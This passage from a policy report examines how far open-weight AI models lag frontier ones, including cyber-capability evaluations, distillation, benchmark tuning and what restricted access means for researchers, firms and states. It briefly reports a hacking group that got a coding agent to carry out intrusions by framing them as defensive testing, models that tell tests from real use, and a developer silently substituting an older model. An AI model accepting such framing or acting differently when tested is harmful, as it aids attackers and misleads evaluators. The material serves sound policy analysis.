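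The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make up for some of a weaker model's failures by running it more often, unless the model can't do a necessary step at all.

AISI warned that these results don't predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, these two closed models made some of the largest advances in cyberattack capability that AISI had measured.

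### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, 16 times as many as GPT-3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before the weights were due.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. The table compares the models on "The Last Ones" and on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. The average ExploitBench score for the leading American models comes from The Decoder.

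| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries, so its average result understates what it can do on a good attempt. But on ExploitBench it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the leading models achieved for about half of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of these attempts.

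UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and their overall cyber score for the model is based on ExploitBench alone. They also ran the American models without safeguards, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The assessment doesn't give a lag in months, but it suggests that open models had not matched April's advances more than three months later. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the gap on cyber tasks as real but narrowing. AISI's earlier comparison supports this for closed models released up to February, but it is too early to tell whether the same is true of the stronger models that followed.

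### Predicted and observed lags

Anyone who argues that rising costs and secrecy slow diffusion has to explain why lags aren't longer. The highest known cost of a training run rose more than tenfold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, and the largest developers disclosed less about their methods. Yet the average open-weight lag is only about a month longer than before.

Epoch's four-month lag is also surprisingly short. In the earlier model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget needs 19 months to catch up, nearly five times as long, but that figure assumes a flat budget and no distillation. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps each change in the rows below it. Hardware improves 1.4x a year in every row.

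| Assumption | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| Flat follower's budget, algorithms improve 3x a year | 19 months |
| Follower's budget grows 2.4x a year | 12 months |
| Distillation cuts the compute gap to a third | 6 months |
| Algorithms improve 6x a year | 5 months |

The last two rows are close to what Epoch observed, especially by its stricter standard. However, the model has enough adjustable numbers to fit almost any lag, so to find out which assumptions are right, we need to look at what else they predict.

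### Faster catch-up

Algorithms may improve much faster than 3x a year, which would soon let followers reach the leader's old level with far less compute, but this can't explain a four-month lag by itself. If the leader spends ten times as much and the follower's budget grows 2.4x a year, algorithms would have to improve about 300x a year, and the highest estimate mentioned earlier was 60x. A six-month lag would require only 30x, so the conclusion depends a lot on whether we use Epoch's generous standard or its strict one.

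If this explanation is right, followers should need much less compute than the leader did a few months earlier, and they do. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 11 times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. If better algorithms alone made up the difference in compute, their efficiency must have improved at a rate of well over 100x a year. If distillation had cut that difference to a third, a rate of about 17x a year would have been enough. But Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and a large error there would change the result.

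Better algorithms also help the leader, so they don't bring a follower closer to the frontier. This fits the index, where the average gap was 7 points before October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026.

### Well-funded followers

In the model, higher costs don't lengthen the lag if the leader's and outsiders' budgets grow equally fast. If only the leader's budget had grown, the lag would have increased by about seven months a year. That clearly hasn't happened to the best open-weight developers. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to a fairly steady gap in compute.

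This is the best explanation of why the lag has been stable. It also implies that the lag will grow if the leaders start to outspend their followers by more. With both budgets growing 2.4x a year, doubling the spending gap would add between three and four months to the lag, and widening it by about a fifth would add one month. Epoch reports that the gap in training compute between open models and the frontier has grown somewhat, and Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years because of export controls and slow Chinese chip production.

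The measured lag is also that of the fastest follower, so it is of little use for judging how far behind a university or small company would be if it trained its own model. Their budgets may not have grown at all. High costs can keep nearly everyone from training frontier models without lengthening the open-weight lag, as long as one or two rich followers keep publishing their weights. Premise 1 of the argument can therefore be true even if premise 4 is false.

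### Distillation

If followers rely on distillation, they should do best on tasks where they can buy a leader's answers, and worst where the leader restricts its model or safeguards block the request. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern. Cloutier and colleagues say K3, released only five weeks after Claude Fable 5, may score higher than Fable 5 on their general set of agent tasks. But K3 was far behind on writing attacks, which closed models often refuse to do for ordinary customers. The Decoder also suggested distillation as a possible reason for the gap.

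A simpler explanation, though, is that writing working attacks is hard, and developers may have to train models for it by extensive trial and error, which takes compute that Moonshot might not have. Epoch AI similarly argues that copying answers helps with reasoning in general, but that followers probably still need to do this kind of training themselves.

A better test would come after leading developers restrict more of their models. If distillation is important, open models should fall further behind in the restricted capabilities while keeping pace in others. If they catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly as they did with earlier models, distillation probably matters less than the developers complaining about it believe.

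### Tuning for benchmarks

Open-weight developers may also train their models to score well on popular public benchmarks. If so, their models should look closer to the frontier on those benchmarks than on private or unfamiliar ones.

Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and considers tuning to public benchmarks a plausible reason. Its *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on Epoch's own test of whether models understand photographs of furniture assembly, though that might also mean that they are worse at interpreting images. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that the Artificial Analysis index misrepresents the frontier and makes open models look closer to it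 than they are. He expects them to stay close in coding, where developers have plenty of public data and can check answers automatically.

The true general lag could therefore be a few months longer than the headline figures. But tuning affects the trend only if open developers now do more of it, relative to closed ones, than they did in 2023, and none of this evidence shows that they do.

### Models missing from the data

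Epoch can only score models with enough public benchmark results, and leading developers don't always release their best models. If those developers now hold back stronger models for longer, the measured lag could stay the same while the true lag grows.

Internal use before release also adds to outsiders' wait. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also calculate that Anthropic released Fable 5 after 114 days, if it finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. If we add Epoch's four months to those 114 days, the public would get an open equivalent nearly eight months after the closed model finished training.

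The second delay was about half as long as the first, so these two cases don't suggest that longer delays are hiding a growing lag. But two models are a small sample, and the mid-February date is an assumption. The cases also leave out models that a developer never releases. The cyber tests offer a partial check because government evaluators can test models that the public can't use. AISI's warning about Mythos Preview suggests that, at least for cyberattacks, the frontier had moved further ahead by April than AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months implies.

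## What slower spread does to researchers, firms and states

A delay of a few months can be serious or barely noticeable, depending on whether a group needs to use a model, hold its weights, know how the developer made it, or train one of its own. Researchers tend to lack the weights and the know-how. Smaller firms can usually buy hosted access but have little control over its terms. Most states could not train a frontier model even if they knew how.

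### Researchers

A researcher with hosted access can question a model, score its answers and try to get around its safeguards. Some developers also let customers train a hosted model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and change.

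Research that relies on hosted access is hard to replicate. A team that has downloaded the weights can run the same model years later, while a hosted model may have changed or disappeared by then. Researchers also may not know which model is answering. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer requests that looked like distillation attempts, without telling the user, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Suppose Fable 5 would get 80% of a test's questions right and Opus 4.8 would get 60%. If the service diverted a tenth of the questions, the researcher would measure 78% and mistake that for Fable 5's score. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release.

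Access to a model's weights also lets researchers study its internals, remove parts of it, or retrain it and compare the results. This may become more important as behavioural tests become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up before release. Studying the model's internals might reveal it, but a customer who receives only answers can't do that.

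Access to a model's weights doesn't let researchers answer every question about it. Researchers without the training data will struggle to tell whether the model solved a problem or had already seen the solution. They also need the training code to repeat the run with one change and find out what caused a particular behaviour.

An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier is often good enough for research on how language models work in general, but it is less useful for studying risks that first appear in the most capable models. Researchers who want to study those risks need the developer's permission, and there is no agreed standard for how much access a developer should give. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining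 it. RUSI expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated. About 40 experts discussed the problem at a meeting in May, and RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes current arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies.

Pilz and colleagues recommend a compromise in which developers give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. This would allow much of the research without an irreversible public release. But if developers decide who counts as responsible, they choose their own critics, so an independent body would be better placed to select the researchers.

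Public release lets more people look for flaws, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee anyone will find them. Release also makes flaws harder to fix, because a developer can correct a hosted model for every user at once but can't make people replace copies they have downloaded.

### Firms that buy from their competitors

A small software company rarely needs to train a frontier model because it can buy access to one, and the price of a given capability has fallen quickly. But the company selling that access may also sell a competing product.

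Suppose a company charges $100 a month for a programming assistant and pays $60 of that for a hosted model, which costs the supplier $20 to run. If the supplier launches its own assistant for $80 and the company matches that price, the company's margin falls from $40 to $20, and it still has to pay its staff from that. The supplier makes $60 from each customer it serves directly and $40 from each customer the company keeps. It could also use a new model in its own assistant before selling access to anyone else.

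Open-weight models limit how much the supplier can charge. If a model from four months ago is good enough and costs $25 a month to host, the company can switch, and the supplier can't keep charging $60. The supplier can charge a large premium only for work that open models can't yet do. If open-weight models fell further behind, smaller firms would therefore depend more on their suppliers, even if hosted access kept getting cheaper. In their paper on adapting to AI, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues list lower market concentration as one benefit of open release.

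Many start-ups already rely on open-weight models. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, wrote to the US government after reports that it might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the letter cites a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator. Nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosting companies or on their own hardware. The association was lobbying to keep these models available, and start-ups are probably more willing to switch than a large firm with years of software built around one supplier. Still, the survey suggests that open models are a practical alternative for many firms.

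Smaller developers can also specialise. Pilz and colleagues give examples of models that were weaker than GPT-4 overall but better at finance, coding assistance or role-playing. This strategy works less well when a large company builds its model into products that customers already use, because the customers may stay even after a competitor catches up. It also fails where a small advantage decides who wins. In algorithmic trading, a firm with a slightly worse model may lose money on every trade, while an accountant with the same model may just spend a little longer checking its work.

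Hosted access can also stop without warning. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 under a government order, customers who used them through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task. Buying the same model through two cloud companies would not have helped, because the order applied to Anthropic. A firm that wants protection needs a second model from a different developer and software that works with both.

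### What a state can control

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to an index from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. All fifty top-ranked general-purpose models come from these two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski use this index and a review of national programmes to argue that most other states cannot train frontier models, but can still control how they run models, what data they use and whose laws apply.

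Their case against competing at the frontier rests mostly on cost. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion. The owner has to keep reinvesting as chips become obsolete, and needs researchers with experience found in few countries. A determined state could train a model as good as last year's best, but would then have to start again to keep up.

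The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much.

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips. To get them, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. About 70% of the national projects in the index have at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies may therefore end up depending on American chip makers instead.

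Woodward and Rogoyski think the following kinds of control are affordable. The costs are their rough estimates.

| What the state controls | What it pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic data centres for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and rules | Legal power over data and audits of the systems in use | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions |
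| National models | Further training of open-weight models for local languages and needs | Single-digit millions per model |
| Evaluation and skills | Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions a year |

The first estimate looks plausible. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. At the 100,000-chip cluster's cost per chip, the equipment for one copy would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A country could buy enough equipment to run fifty copies for $100 million to $160 million, and each copy could serve many users at once.

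Under Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy, important organisations would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one from each producing country, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They would store its weights in their own country, have enough chips to run it, and regularly practise switching to it. Governments would negotiate assurances of access to American models, including published criteria for restrictions and exceptions for allies. Small states could share computing centres. All of them would keep spending on ordinary cybersecurity and on training people, which the two expect to bring more security per pound than training a model.

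The fallback depends on a supply of new open-weight models. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) discusses possible Chinese restrictions on exports of the country's most advanced models. Washington may also restrict the use of Chinese models. Stored weights would still work, but without a better release, a country that was four months behind the frontier would be 16 months behind a year later.

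How much slower spread matters depends on the task. Sorting through security alerts, deciding which repairs are urgent and reviewing code often don't need a frontier model. United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why* puts more weight on getting the best models as soon as possible for tasks such as finding malware or supporting soldiers. It still recommends that Australia secure access to frontier models instead of competing at the frontier, and invest in areas where it has an advantage, such as critical minerals and specialised datasets.

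### Will AI get its own Galileo?

President Emmanuel Macron of France responded to the June shutdown by warning that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. European leaders met President Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive. SC Media UK reported that many security experts found Washington's restrictions understandable, given the fear that attackers would get around the models' safeguards.

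Around the same time, the European Commission announced a package to strengthen the EU's own AI and cloud industries, and a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. The shutdown strengthened the argument for such projects, but it may not have caused them, since large programmes usually take months to prepare. Interest in alternatives was already growing before June. For example, Latin America's Latam-GPT came out in February, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

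Woodward and Rogoyski compare this search for alternatives to the history of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. In their account, the possibility of losing access was enough to justify the expense.

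This is good evidence that friendly countries will pay for an alternative to a service that already works. They may have a stronger motive with AI, because Washington has actually withdrawn models from allied users. Woodward and Rogoyski add that assurances are harder to believe when the supplier is a private company with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as its government.

The comparison gives much less reason to think the alternative would succeed. A navigation system's task changes fairly little, so a latecomer can eventually match the original. A European frontier model that matched the leading American models at release could be well behind a year later, and Europe would have to pay for another. Navigation satellites can also serve any number of users at no extra cost, while each additional user of an AI model requires more computing power.

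But states have more options with AI than they had with GPS. They can buy from several American companies or from Chinese ones, or download open weights for free. The closest equivalent to Galileo may therefore be a reserve of chips and stored weights that a country can use when foreign services fail. The stored models would be less capable than frontier models, but the reserve would cost far less than training a new frontier model every year.

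The countries that control frontier models have reasons not to drive others to look for alternatives. Jamison writes that the alternative to restricting a technology is to spread it so widely that the rest of the world depends on it. Dependent customers bring in revenue and influence, but only as long as they trust the supply enough to stay.

### The case for delay

The argument for slower spread, despite its drawbacks, is that some capabilities could do serious harm, and that it is safer if fewer people have them while others prepare.

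The number of organisations that have a dangerous model matters even if each one is fairly careful. If each had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, by accident or through misuse, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 5% with 5 organisations and 63% with 100. These figures assume that the risks are equal and independent. The risk is higher if careless or hostile groups are among those that get the model later.

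Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. The leading developers could use this period to warn governments and to build defences with better models than attackers will eventually have. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends staged release to give society more time to adapt.

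Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three ways to reduce harm once a capability has spread. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, for example through better detection and prosecution of hackers. Defence stops an attack from succeeding, for example by repairing the flaw it relies on. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, for example by giving hospitals backup power. All three take time to put in place, and a delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare them. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood.

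How much a delay helps also depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. In cybersecurity, defenders with a better model can find a flaw before attackers with a weaker one exploit it. In biology, Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A delay could still give governments time to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

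Delay harms some people who would have used the capability well. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing knowledge of viruses from a model could hinder terrorists but also students and scientists who want to fight disease. Similarly, in July 2026 a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that cybersecurity defenders need comparably capable models if attackers use advanced AI. Some of these companies benefit commercially from open models, but their point applies to any defender left off a developer's access list while attackers get a similar model elsewhere.

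Slower spread also concentrates power. Even if each restriction lasts only six months, the same organisations may get every new model first and so have a permanent lead. A government that influences who gets access can reward companies that cooperate with it. RUSI suggests that this gives it power over developers too, since being a trusted partner of the US government may be worth a lot of money. Hosted access also lets whoever controls the service monitor its use. Woodward and Rogoyski connect this to work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how a state at the centre of an economic network can cut others off or watch what passes through.

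The Stimson Center argues that restricting access also diverts attention from repairing vulnerable systems. It notes that Mythos can find flaws much faster than existing procedures can handle them, and that the Trump administration proposed cutting the US cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027. It accepts, though, that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. A government can restrict access and still fund repairs, so the conflict between the two is mainly political. But the delay does little good if the government neglects repairs.

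### Six months for a bank, a hospital and an attacker

Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For six months, it lets only selected organisations use the model, including a large bank and the companies that make widely used software. A small hospital is not on the list. After six months, anyone can use an equally capable model. All the numbers below are invented to show how the effects differ.

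The bank and the hospital each have 100 flaws that the model could find but attackers have not yet found. Of these, 80 are in products from outside suppliers and 20 are in the organisation's own systems. The suppliers use the model to find flaws, and their updates fix ten a month. The bank installs each update after one month. It also uses the model on its own systems and repairs all 20 flaws there within four months. The hospital has few technical staff and installs updates after three months.

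| After six months | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws repaired in its own systems | 20 | 0 |
| Flaws removed by suppliers' updates | 50 | 30 |
| Flaws left | 30 | 70 |
| Of those left, flaws with a published update | 10 | 30 |

If the model had been released to everyone immediately, attackers would have had it while both organisations still had all 100 flaws. The delay therefore makes both safer, but the bank benefits more than twice as much. The hospital benefits only because its suppliers had access.

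The last row matters because an update can reveal the flaw it fixes. Even without a frontier model, a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Each update from the suppliers therefore makes the hospital more vulnerable for up to three months. If the developer withholds the whole model, the hospital also has to wait to use it for harmless work such as summarising documents.

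A six-month delay in public release would set back a criminal group that depends on publicly available models. Some evidence suggests that hosted access matters to attackers. In 2025 Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's account, the group presented the work to the model as defensive testing, and the model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Withholding the model would have made that operation harder. But a delay would not hold back a state that has its own equally capable model or has stolen the restricted one, and any attacker could still exploit default passwords and old software flaws in the meantime.

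If a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model after only four months, the bank will still have 50 flaws and the hospital 90. The hospital gets most of its benefit late because it installs updates slowly. Extending the delay from six months to a year would leave the hospital with only the 20 flaws in its own systems, but the developer can't count on rivals taking that long.

With access to the model, the hospital could remove at most those 20 flaws in the first six months, and only if it had staff to repair them. Installing updates after one month instead of three would also remove 20, and would shorten the time in which attackers can learn from the updates. Neither measure would protect the hospital from every attack, so it would still need offline copies of its records and a way to treat patients while its computers are down.
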